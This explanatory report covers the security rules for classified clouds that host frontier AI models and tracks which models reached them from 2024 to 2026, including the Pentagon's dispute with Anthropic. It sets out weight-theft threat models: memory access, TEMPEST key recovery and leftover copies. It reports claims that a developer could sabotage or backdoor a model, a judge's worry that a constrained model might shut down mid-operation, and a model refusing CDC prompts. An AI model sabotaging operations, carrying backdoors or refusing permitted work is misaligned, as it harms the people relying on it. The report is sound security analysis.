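At Impact Level 5, a department instruction calls for administrators to use tokens from a federal agency or an approved issuer, but DISA wrote in January 2025 that the department was not enforcing this for providers' administrators. At Impact Level 6, the provider's administrators need the same kind of government-run token as the analyst. Off-premises providers have to settle the details with the defense offices that oversee contractor security. A token does not prevent theft by its owner or by malicious software that takes over the owner's computer after login.

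As at the lower levels, the mission owner controls the encryption keys to its stored data. It must not use one key for all the data or for large parts of it, so that it can destroy a small part without losing the rest. If the analyst saves the Secret fuel document on an Impact Level 5 system by mistake, the cloud may make several copies in places that nobody can easily trace, and the provider can't shut down a shared system to wipe the disks. The mission owner can instead delete the file's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups, without having to tell the provider that the system held a secret.

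The method works only on encrypted copies. The office must separately clear any readable copies, for example in the memory of a running virtual machine. For finished applications, DISA's storage encryption rule covers data that the service keeps but not data that the service only processes in real time.

This gap matters a great deal for model weights because a busy service may keep them in its AI chips' memory around the clock, in a form the chips can use. Encrypting the stored file protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but it offers little protection from an attacker who can read the running machine's memory, whether through a hypervisor flaw or with administrator rights.

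### The right to attack the system

At Impact Level 6, the Defense Department may run penetration tests on the provider's hosting environments and services at any time, from outside and inside. DISA states this right only for Impact Level 6. The department can send its own testers, using methods it has approved, instead of relying on the firm the provider hired.

Tests from inside are especially useful because a Secret cloud has few external connections and the more likely attacker already has a SIPRNet account. The department has to coordinate the tests with the provider, which makes a complete surprise difficult. The rule also sets no minimum number of tests and, like the ordinary control on penetration testing, does not specify how skilled the testers must be. The right to test is therefore only as useful as the department makes it through the frequency of its tests and its choice of testers.

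### Who may work on the system

Providers do not normally allow their staff to read customers' data, but DISA points out that some could gain access to it through their duties. It therefore sets rules on citizenship and background checks for anyone with access to the systems. These were the minimums in January 2025:

| Level | Who may have access | Background investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Anyone, including foreigners | Tier 1 |
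| Impact Level 4 | US citizens, nationals and "US persons", who include permanent residents | Tier 2 |
| Impact Level 5 | As at Impact Level 4 | Tier 2 without access to customer data, Tier 4 with it |
| Impact Level 6 | US citizens | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 if the job could affect the whole government or operations worldwide |

The tiers are the federal government's standard background investigations, and their numbers do not form a single scale. Tiers 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust, while Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security positions. Tier 3 supports a Secret clearance and Tier 5 a Top Secret clearance.

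A provider can reduce the number of people who need a Tier 5 investigation, the highest tier, by giving administrators only the rights they need for a task while they are doing it. For the most sensitive work at Impact Level 6, the supervisor then needs Tier 5 and the subordinate Tier 3. If the servers share a space with something more sensitive, everyone who enters alone must meet that space's requirement. The provider also needs at least five people with a Tier 5 investigation to attend higher-level meetings with the government.

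The June 2026 update tightened these rules, according to InfusionPoints. It quotes DISA's new text as "ALL CSP PERSONNEL ARE CONSIDERED ADMINISTRATORS who have access to the information systems", where CSP means cloud service provider. A provider can no longer count only people with special permissions as administrators. InfusionPoints interprets "access" as any meaningful electronic access, which would include developers, support staff, outside vendors and anyone on call at night. An AI company's engineer who logged in to keep a model running would also count under that interpretation.

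The update also makes Tier 3 the baseline investigation for everyone with system access at Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6. The baseline for Impact Level 4 was Tier 2, so people who handle only unclassified data now undergo the kind of investigation used for Secret clearances. InfusionPoints does not say whether the higher tiers in the January 2025 text still apply to the most sensitive jobs. At Impact Level 6, a worker also needs US citizenship, eligibility for classified access and a need to know, because a Tier 3 investigation alone does not give access to Secret material.

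Many providers will not be able to comply immediately, because the government carries out the investigations and decides how long they take. InfusionPoints advises providers to agree on interim access with the authorizing official until their staff have the required investigations. During that period, some people without the required investigation may still be working on the systems. InfusionPoints argues that the department should phase the rules in.

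The update allows escorts only for people who need to enter the building but have no electronic access, such as cleaners, repair crews, delivery workers and inspectors. Anyone who can log in, connect remotely, run commands or see protected information must qualify personally, according to InfusionPoints, and cannot use an escort to avoid the investigation. This rule is relevant to arrangements such as Microsoft's "digital escorts", in which US staff entered commands on behalf of engineers abroad.

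A background investigation makes it harder for a foreign service to place an agent on the provider's staff. It is much less useful against an employee who passes honestly and later changes sides or is blackmailed. The citizenship rule has the same weakness, because foreign services also recruit citizens.

Other rules have to limit the damage that a cleared insider can do. The mission owner, who is the cloud customer, must restrict its administrators' rights, and DISA also requires it to name the people responsible for controlling the most powerful accounts. Those limits apply to the mission owner's own part of the cloud, so they do not restrict a provider's administrator who works on the underlying hypervisor and may be able to access the model weights in memory.

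## Top-secret clouds run for the intelligence agencies

If the fuel document also quoted an intercepted phone call, it could reveal how the United States listens to its enemy. The document would therefore probably become sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and the analyst could no longer put it in the Secret cloud. DISA's guide covers information only up to Secret. Anything above that level is handled under the department's existing policies and in the intelligence agencies' clouds.

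DISA does not say why it stops there, but the cutoff matches a division of authority, since the Director of National Intelligence, not the Defense Department, sets the rules for handling SCI. The director's two most important directives for a top-secret cloud are Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, which covers the approval of computer systems, and ICD 705, which covers the rooms that house them.

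### Who accepts the risk

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, issued the current version of ICD 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, in October 2024. The directive applies to every intelligence community system that handles SCI, and to other systems that the agencies run mostly with national intelligence money.

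Each agency head appoints one or more authorizing officials, who must be government employees and normally include the agency's chief information officer. The official names a separate assessor to test the system, then authorizes it, authorizes it with conditions or refuses, and must give reasons in writing. The official may delegate the decision only if a breach would do low or moderate harm, which probably rules out delegation for a cloud that holds top-secret files.

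By default, the intelligence community's chief information officer authorizes IT services that support the whole community, known as "services of common concern," but can delegate this to the agency that provides the service. Each agency's own official authorizes the systems that the agency funds, operates or manages. This looks much like the Pentagon's two approvals, with one for the shared service and another for each system that uses it.

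Agencies are supposed to accept one another's assessments without repeating the tests, unless an authorizing official thinks new tests are necessary. They must also accept decisions by Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand about those countries' own systems that hold American intelligence at an equivalent level. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one assessment can affect every agency that relies on it. ODNI says that a risk one agency accepts is in effect a risk for all of them.

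ICD 503 leaves the details of security controls to standards that the intelligence community's chief information officer issues, so it has no list of controls to compare with the Impact Level 6 baseline. According to Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503*, which describes earlier versions of the directive, those standards may draw on NIST and on the committee behind CNSSI 1253, so the two regimes probably share many controls. The 2024 text requires agencies to monitor their systems continuously and to treat users inside the network as possible threats.

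Under the directive, authorizing officials are to weigh security against the mission, cost, schedule, performance, counterintelligence and civil liberties. The directive does not mention a supplier's trade secrets, so an official could comply fully without considering how the theft of model weights would harm the company that trained them.

### From one supplier to several

The CIA bought the first commercial cloud for top-secret intelligence work. It awarded the Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract to Amazon Web Services (AWS) on February 14, 2013, according to a U.S. Court of Federal Claims opinion. The CIA had judged Amazon's proposal far superior to IBM's, despite its higher price.

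IBM challenged the award before the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears contract disputes. In *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), one of the few official public documents about the deal, GAO sided with IBM and recommended that the CIA reopen negotiations. Amazon then went to court, as CRN's *Amazon Files Court Complaint Over CIA Cloud Contract* reported, and it kept the contract. Nextgov's *A big win for Big Blue* (2013) reported that GAO had said the contract could be worth up to $600 million over a start-up phase and four years.

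CRN, citing GAO's account, reported that Amazon would build and run a version of its public cloud on the CIA's premises. This gave the CIA commercial technology and Amazon's engineers while keeping its secrets in its own facilities. Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) reported that by July 2014 the cloud was about to open to all 17 intelligence agencies, which would pay only for what they used.

It began to go live that August. Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) relayed a favorable review by an NSA engineering chief speaking at an Amazon-sponsored conference. The article also included the argument that one shared infrastructure is more secure than the many older ones it replaces. That is plausible, since a single modern system is easier to patch and monitor, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service a single place to attack.

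AWS dates its first top-secret region, Top Secret-East, to the same year. A region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one location. AWS added a region for Secret data in 2017. In December 2021 it announced Top Secret-West, more than 1,000 miles from the northern Virginia complex that serves the agencies, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021). A second region keeps services running if the first fails, but a model developer may then have to protect a second copy of its weights.

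In 2020 the CIA awarded a new cloud contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), to several companies. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* described it as larger than JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google confirmed that it had won a place on C2E. Amazon, which had been running the CIA's cloud for years, would not confirm its own place. Winning a place did not mean that a company already had a working top-secret region.

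Microsoft had a top-secret cloud by January 2026, when it put an OpenAI model into its government clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) calls both clouds "air-gapped", the word Amazon uses for its top-secret regions. Google and Oracle were among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's top-secret networks, but the agreement does not show whose data centers they would use or how isolated those are.

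Defense One explains "air-gapped" only as shut off from the internet. The term can mislead here, as it can with SIPRNet, because a cloud that serves many agencies in many buildings has to be reachable from those buildings. ODNI also requires agencies to permit connections between their authorized systems and those of the Defense Department, other federal bodies and foreign partners, as long as the connections meet its standards. Someone who has taken over a computer on a connected classified network may therefore be able to reach a top-secret region.

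### What ICD 705 requires of a room

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that an intelligence agency has approved for SCI. Under ICD 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), people may store, process, use or discuss SCI only in a SCIF. A data center that processes SCI must therefore be a SCIF.

The agency head, or an official the head appoints, accredits each SCIF. To waive the common rules, an agency must document a mission need and get the signature of the agency head or a second official, who cannot be the accrediting official. Agencies need a waiver even to exceed the standard, because ODNI wants every agency to be able to use the others' SCIFs.

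The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires each facility to have a continuous enclosure. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, above any ceiling tiles, and builders must seal the gaps around every pipe and duct. The suggested standard wall has three layers of wallboard with sound-absorbing material inside. If SCI is left out in the open and the site has no other layers of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood to slow an intruder. Any vent larger than 96 square inches needs bars, a grille or closely spaced baffles, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction.

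Under the normal soundproofing standard, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Conference rooms with amplified sound must meet a stricter standard. These rules only prevent accidental overhearing. According to the specifications, they are not meant to defeat deliberate interception with listening equipment.

The changing currents in a computer give off weak radio signals and cause small fluctuations in nearby wires, and an eavesdropper with a good receiver may be able to work out some of the data from them. The government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. Metal foil shielding in the walls weakens the radio signals before they get out. Metal pipes can carry signals through the foil, so they may need grounding or a section of non-conducting material.

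Not every SCIF has such shielding. A TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and calls for shielding if signals would be too strong at the edge of the area around the building that the site can inspect for eavesdroppers. A data center in the middle of a large guarded site might need none, while the same machines in an office block might need a lot.

It is uncertain how much an attacker could learn about model weights from leaked signals. A faint signal from a room where thousands of chips are working at once would be a poor way to copy such large files. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and an attacker who recovered it from leaked signals could decrypt a copy of the weight file obtained some other way.

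Finally, the room needs an alarm whenever nobody is in it. Every perimeter door has a switch and a motion sensor, and the alarm system needs 24 hours of backup power. If the system fails, people with SCI access must stay in the room, or guards must watch it from outside, until it works again. The time allowed for guards to respond depends on how the SCI is stored:

| Storage | Response time in the United States |
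|---|---|
| Closed: staff lock the material in approved safes | 15 minutes |
| Open, with other layers of security around the room | 15 minutes |
| Open, without them | 5 minutes |

A fenced compound with a guarded gate counts as another layer, and so does a military base. A burglar could still pull several drives from a rack in five minutes, so the alarm is of limited use without strong walls and encrypted storage.

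### Fitting AI chips into a SCIF

The agencies wrote these specifications largely with offices in mind, and included pages on telephones, conference rooms and which way a monitor should face. Some of the rules fit a data center easily. As at Impact Level 6, a room of running servers normally has to qualify for open storage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lifts the sound requirement for doors if the room is declared a non-discussion area, which suits a server room because nobody needs to hold classified conversations there.

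Cooling is harder because AI chips turn a lot of electricity into heat in a small space, and air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the perimeter. A square duct ten inches wide exceeds the 96-square-inch limit. A large hall would need far bigger openings, each with bars and a hatch for inspecting them. Liquid cooling needs less air but brings more pipes through the wall, and a TEMPEST specialist may want to interrupt the metal ones.

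Under the specifications, builders are to keep all such openings to a minimum, and electrical lines "should" enter at a single point. Data center designers often want two separate power feeds so that one accident cannot cut off both. A compromise is possible because the wording is "should" and the accrediting official can approve equivalent measures, but the operator has to negotiate it.

Attackers can also get in through the systems that control cooling and power, which equipment suppliers often monitor remotely. The agency must record every such outside connection and the measures that protect it from intruders. An attacker who got into the cooling controls could perhaps overheat the chips and shut the model down, but would not get the weights.

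These rules make an accelerator hall slower and more expensive to build, though not impossible to accredit, and the difficulty grows with the size of the hall. A few racks that run a finished model can fit into an agency's existing room, while a training cluster needs a building designed around the rules. Thiergart and colleagues base their own building standard on ICD 705 but suggest that ICD 705 may need an update and a supplement for AI data centers.

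### "Impact Level 7"

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, and added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later. The announcement referred to "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* described it as the level for clouds that handle top-secret and other highly sensitive information.

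DISA's January 2025 guide does not define an Impact Level 7. For that level, it has no baseline of controls, no rules on who may share the cloud and no procedure for a provisional authorization. A company that says it "meets IL7" is claiming a rating that is not in the Pentagon's published system. If the system handles SCI, the relevant approvals are authorization of the system under ICD 503 and accreditation of the room under ICD 705.

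The announcement said that the eight companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products at both levels, but it did not specify which of them had those approvals. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them already had full authorization, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. According to Breaking Defense, some companies were already on contract while others were still working out the details, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available.

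### What an outsider can check

The two directives and the 2021 building specifications are public. The 2013 contract dispute produced a court opinion and a redacted GAO decision, and the providers announce new regions and models at their discretion. Outsiders can use these sources to work out which rules apply to a top-secret region and roughly when some of the regions opened.

The public cannot verify whether a particular region follows the rules, because the government does not publish the assessors' findings or the conditions that authorizing officials attach. ICD 705 requires agencies to report waivers to the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, not to the public. The threat that a room has to withstand is also secret, because the lists that officials use to judge technical threats are classified, and information linking a threat level to a SCIF's location normally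 is too.

The word "accredited" in a provider's announcement is therefore useful but limited evidence. It means that a government official with access to the test results accepted the risk of putting intelligence secrets in the region. That official had good reason to be careful, because a leak would hurt the agencies. But an outsider cannot tell how narrowly the region passed, or whether anyone asked how hard it would be to copy a model's weights.

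An AI developer may not have much better access to the security assessments. ICD 503 directs agencies to share their assessments with one another, the rest of the government and close allies, but it gives a company whose model runs in the cloud no right to see them. A developer that wants to see the evidence before it hands over its weights would have to get a contract that guarantees access.

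## Which frontier models entered classified clouds, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders learn which models run in classified clouds mainly from announcements, which can be easy to misread. A developer may sign an agreement months before its model's weights reach a classified cloud, and a cloud provider may offer a model there before any agency uses it. It therefore matters whether an announcement describes an agreement, availability or confirmed use.

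### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's clouds

On May 2, 2024, Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for the US intelligence agencies, in a cloud with no internet connection. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the project took 18 months and included an overhaul of an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Only the US government could reach the network, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model.

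The model was static, meaning it could read an analyst's files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this would stop it from learning secrets and later revealing them to someone else. If the weights never change after installation, a stolen copy of them also contains only the developer's work and none of the analysts' documents.

The service was live, but according to Manson it still had to go through the intelligence community's testing and accreditation, so analysts may not yet have been giving it top-secret files.

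Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its service for running OpenAI models had received authorization at Impact Level 6, making it available for Secret defense work. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds. It said government customers had asked for faster access and influenced the release date, but it did not name any customers or say how many users there were.

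GPT-4 had been public for more than 13 months when Microsoft's isolated version went live, while the gap for GPT-5.2 was five weeks. Faster updates give analysts better models, but each delivery of new weights gives attackers another chance to tamper with them.

### Claude, through Palantir

In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and the defense software company Palantir announced that Anthropic's Claude would run on Palantir's platform at Impact Level 6, hosted in Amazon's cloud.

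Claude's use is better documented than any other model's because Anthropic and the government later went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists as undisputed that intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), from The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces an order that also dates the Defense Department's use of Claude in military operations to 2024.

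In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year, which shows why an agency might want a special version.

Anthropic's own approvals did not authorize a cloud service for classified data. In June 2025, Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This allowed Anthropic to support classified projects, but a facility clearance does not authorize a cloud service. The Defense Department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

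Claude may well have been the first frontier model in the Defense Department's own classified work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), that Claude was the first model on classified networks, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, also told DefenseScoop that Anthropic was first. But Claude was not the first frontier model installed in a top-secret cloud. Microsoft's GPT-4 service for the intelligence agencies had gone live six months before the Palantir announcement, though it was still awaiting accreditation.

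Analysts used Claude in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps the military sort and analyze intelligence. By March 2026 the department was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, runs outside the classified clouds. It launched in December 2025 and offers commercial models to service members and civilian staff for data up to Impact Level 5, so the analyst could not use it for the Secret fuel document.

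The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal started with Google's Gemini. The department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

By May 2026, more than 1.3 million department personnel had used GenAI.mil and had sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to a Pentagon press release that DefenseScoop quoted. That is between 15 and 75 prompts per person over five months, so many of them can't have been daily users. The same press release announced new agreements for classified networks, but the 1.3 million figure counts users of GenAI.mil, not users of classified AI.

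The Pentagon also said staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out multistep tasks. In September, however, an official complained to DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox. The department may have been counting simpler assistants that users can set up within the platform.

### The dispute over Claude's terms

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

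The existing terms contained both limits. They allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or block prohibited uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A lawful use could therefore still do the harm Anthropic wanted to prevent.

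The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. In February, he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies, including Anthropic, to accept the terms.

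On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department would designate it a supply chain risk unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defense.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and signed the formal version on March 3.

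For defense purchases, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. DefenseScoop noted that the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth's announcement also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The narrower formal designation excluded the company from supplying national security systems.

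The Pentagon also gave technical reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors.

### Two laws, two courts

The department had relied on two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic filed both a lawsuit in federal district court in California and a petition in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On April 8, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

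On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than comparable AI models. Lin also found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access to a model once the department had installed it.

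Lin pointed to conduct that was inconsistent with the alleged danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports she cited, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

The ruling did not end the ban by itself, because Anthropic also needed to win in the appeals court (Deutscher, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*).

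Anthropic lost in the appeals court on September 25, by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and held that the Pentagon could reasonably designate the company after it refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

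The two rulings seem to concern somewhat different dangers. Lin dealt mainly with the fear that Anthropic would sabotage a model after deployment, and she found no evidence for it. Katsas worried that the model's own constraints could cause trouble even if the company made no further changes to it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the government. A victory would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again, since even Lin accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

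### OpenAI's deal and the agreements of May 2026

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under pressure. The Pentagon therefore accepted some surveillance limits from OpenAI soon after its talks with Anthropic broke down over surveillance, though the two companies' terms may have differed in ways that mattered to the department.

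The May 1 agreements for Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7" networks brought in more suppliers. The eight companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which was added late and is missing from reports that count only seven. xAI, the developer of Grok, is not listed separately because SpaceX had bought it in February.

Of the eight companies, OpenAI and SpaceX brought frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly offered clouds to run them in. Google could provide both. It sells Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers can run in their own buildings with no connection to Google. Google said in April 2025 that this product was authorized for Secret and Top Secret work and could run Gemini. The May announcement did not specify whether the Pentagon would use it.

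NVIDIA and Reflection are known for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Michael told CNBC that working with open models was a new effort for the department, and that he wanted several suppliers of both open and proprietary models. Open models have a clear appeal after the dispute with Anthropic, because the department could keep a downloaded model even if it fell out with the developer.

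An open model largely avoids the problem of theft because its weights are already public, but tampering remains a danger. If the department trained an open model further on classified documents, the new weights might reveal some of their contents and would need the same protection as the documents.

### Moving off Claude

A March 5 memorandum gave the department's offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin moving the operations in Iran to other models. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

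The department missed the deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven system and other Palantir work had switched months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks.

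Michael's remarks are also the best public evidence that other frontier models had entered classified use. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael was the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, so he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as an improvement. His statement that people were using ChatGPT and Grok is therefore more reliable than his comparison of the models' quality.

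Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Microsoft had offered GPT-5.2 in its Secret and Top Secret clouds since January, but if Michael's account is right, the department had made little or no use of it by the time of the dispute. A model's presence in a classified cloud is therefore weak evidence that the military depends on it.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's findings, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It is not clear whether the NSA's work with Mythos also ended.

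Removing a model from a system also leaves behind copies of its weights that need to be erased. The Impact Level 6 rules on disk disposal help, but Anthropic would still have to rely on the department and its contractors to find every copy.

### The deployments side by side

The table covers only classified systems, so it leaves out GenAI.mil. "Available" means that the cloud provider offered the model, whether or not an agency used it.

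| Developer and model | Host | Classification level | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Microsoft's isolated cloud | Top Secret | May 2024 | Live, awaiting accreditation | Manson |
| Anthropic, Claude and Claude Gov | Palantir's platform in Amazon's cloud; other partner platforms not named | Secret on Palantir's platform; otherwise not stated | 2024 to fall 2026 | Confirmed in use, then removed | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; DefenseScoop; company announcement; Prensa Libre |
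| OpenAI models | Microsoft's Secret cloud | Secret | April 2025 | Available | Microsoft's announcement |
| Google, Gemini | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Secret and Top Secret | April 2025 | Available | Google's announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | Secret and Top Secret | January 2026 | Available | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models | Not stated | Classified, level not stated | February 2026 | Agreement | Scientific American |
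| Models and services from the eight companies | Not stated | Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7" | May 2026 | Agreement | DefenseScoop |
| OpenAI, newer versions of ChatGPT | Palantir's Maven; cloud not stated | Classified, level not stated | By September 2026 | In use, according to Michael | Vincent |
| xAI, Grok | Palantir's Maven; cloud not stated | Classified, level not stated | By September 2026 | In use, according to Michael | Vincent |

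## Who does what when a model runs inside a classified cloud

Anthropic built Claude, but other companies ran it on the Defense Department's classified networks. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reported that Palantir and Amazon operated the software platform and the cloud that hosted the model. Palantir was the integrator, a company that combines other companies' products into a system the government can use.

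Two parts of the department are also involved, the mission owner (here, the analyst's office) and the cybersecurity service provider. The provider is a defense organization, authorized by U.S. Cyber Command, that defends other offices' systems and handles security incidents on them. The department's rules set out many of the five parties' duties. The other duties described here are inferred from how AI software and closed networks normally work.

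### Packaging the model and carrying it in

The weights need software to load them, run the calculations and turn the results into text. A developer's package would therefore normally contain the weights, split into many files because of their size, along with this serving software and its settings. It might also contain classifiers, which are smaller models that screen questions and answers for misuse.

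The developer would probably sign the package, as software companies commonly do. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer signs the fingerprints with a private key. Staff at the Secret cloud check the signature with the matching public key, then recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the signed ones. This would detect weights altered in transit, but not weights altered before the developer signed.

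A signature does not keep the weights secret, so the developer would also need to encrypt the package. Someone at the receiving end must have the key to decrypt it, and whoever controls that key can read the weights.

The package of model weights could enter the classified cloud through a one-way link or on a disk that a cleared person carries in. DISA requires an official to approve transfers of data from a higher impact level to a lower one, but that rule doesn't cover the weights, which move from a lower level to a higher one. Other rules for classified networks probably apply, including the requirement to keep malicious software out of the cloud.

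The transfer can leave extra copies behind. Staff may keep the package on an unclassified server while they scan it, and that server may be connected to the internet. A thief who could not get into the Secret cloud might steal the weights from that server instead, so the developer has good reason to ask who deletes that copy and when.

### Loading the model and answering questions

Inside the Secret cloud, the package goes into storage. When a server starts the model, it decrypts the files and spreads the weights across the memory of several AI chips, because a frontier model is too large for one. Each such group of chips holds a complete copy of the weights, so the provider adds a copy whenever it adds a group to serve more analysts.

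According to German, such systems usually keep secret documents in a separate library, indexed by meaning as well as by keyword. When the analyst asks which units are short of fuel, the software searches the documents she is allowed to read and passes the relevant ones to the model, which writes an answer. Many of these systems erase the question and answer when the session ends.

This design keeps one analyst's secrets from reaching another through the model. It does not protect the weights, which stay in the chips' memory after the session ends. It also gives the integrator a lot of influence over the model, since the integrator's software controls which documents the model receives.

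### Logs, patches and new versions

DISA assigns the cloud provider ownership of the logs it creates about its own service, such as logs for billing or detecting attacks, and assigns the department ownership of the logs the mission owner creates. The contract determines which of its logs the provider must share.

The developer may see none of the logs. The DoD chief information officer's 2024 memorandum, *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings*, limits access to security information to people who need it to defend the department's systems. A developer that wanted to know who had opened its weight file would need a contract entitling it to that information, and probably cleared staff to read the log. The memorandum was due to expire in February 2025, but GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* lists a version issued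 on July 23, 2025, which suggests that the department kept it in force.

DISA gives cloud providers 30 days to fix high and critical weaknesses and 90 days to fix moderate ones. The developer can write a fix for its own serving software, but someone with access to the Secret cloud has to install it.

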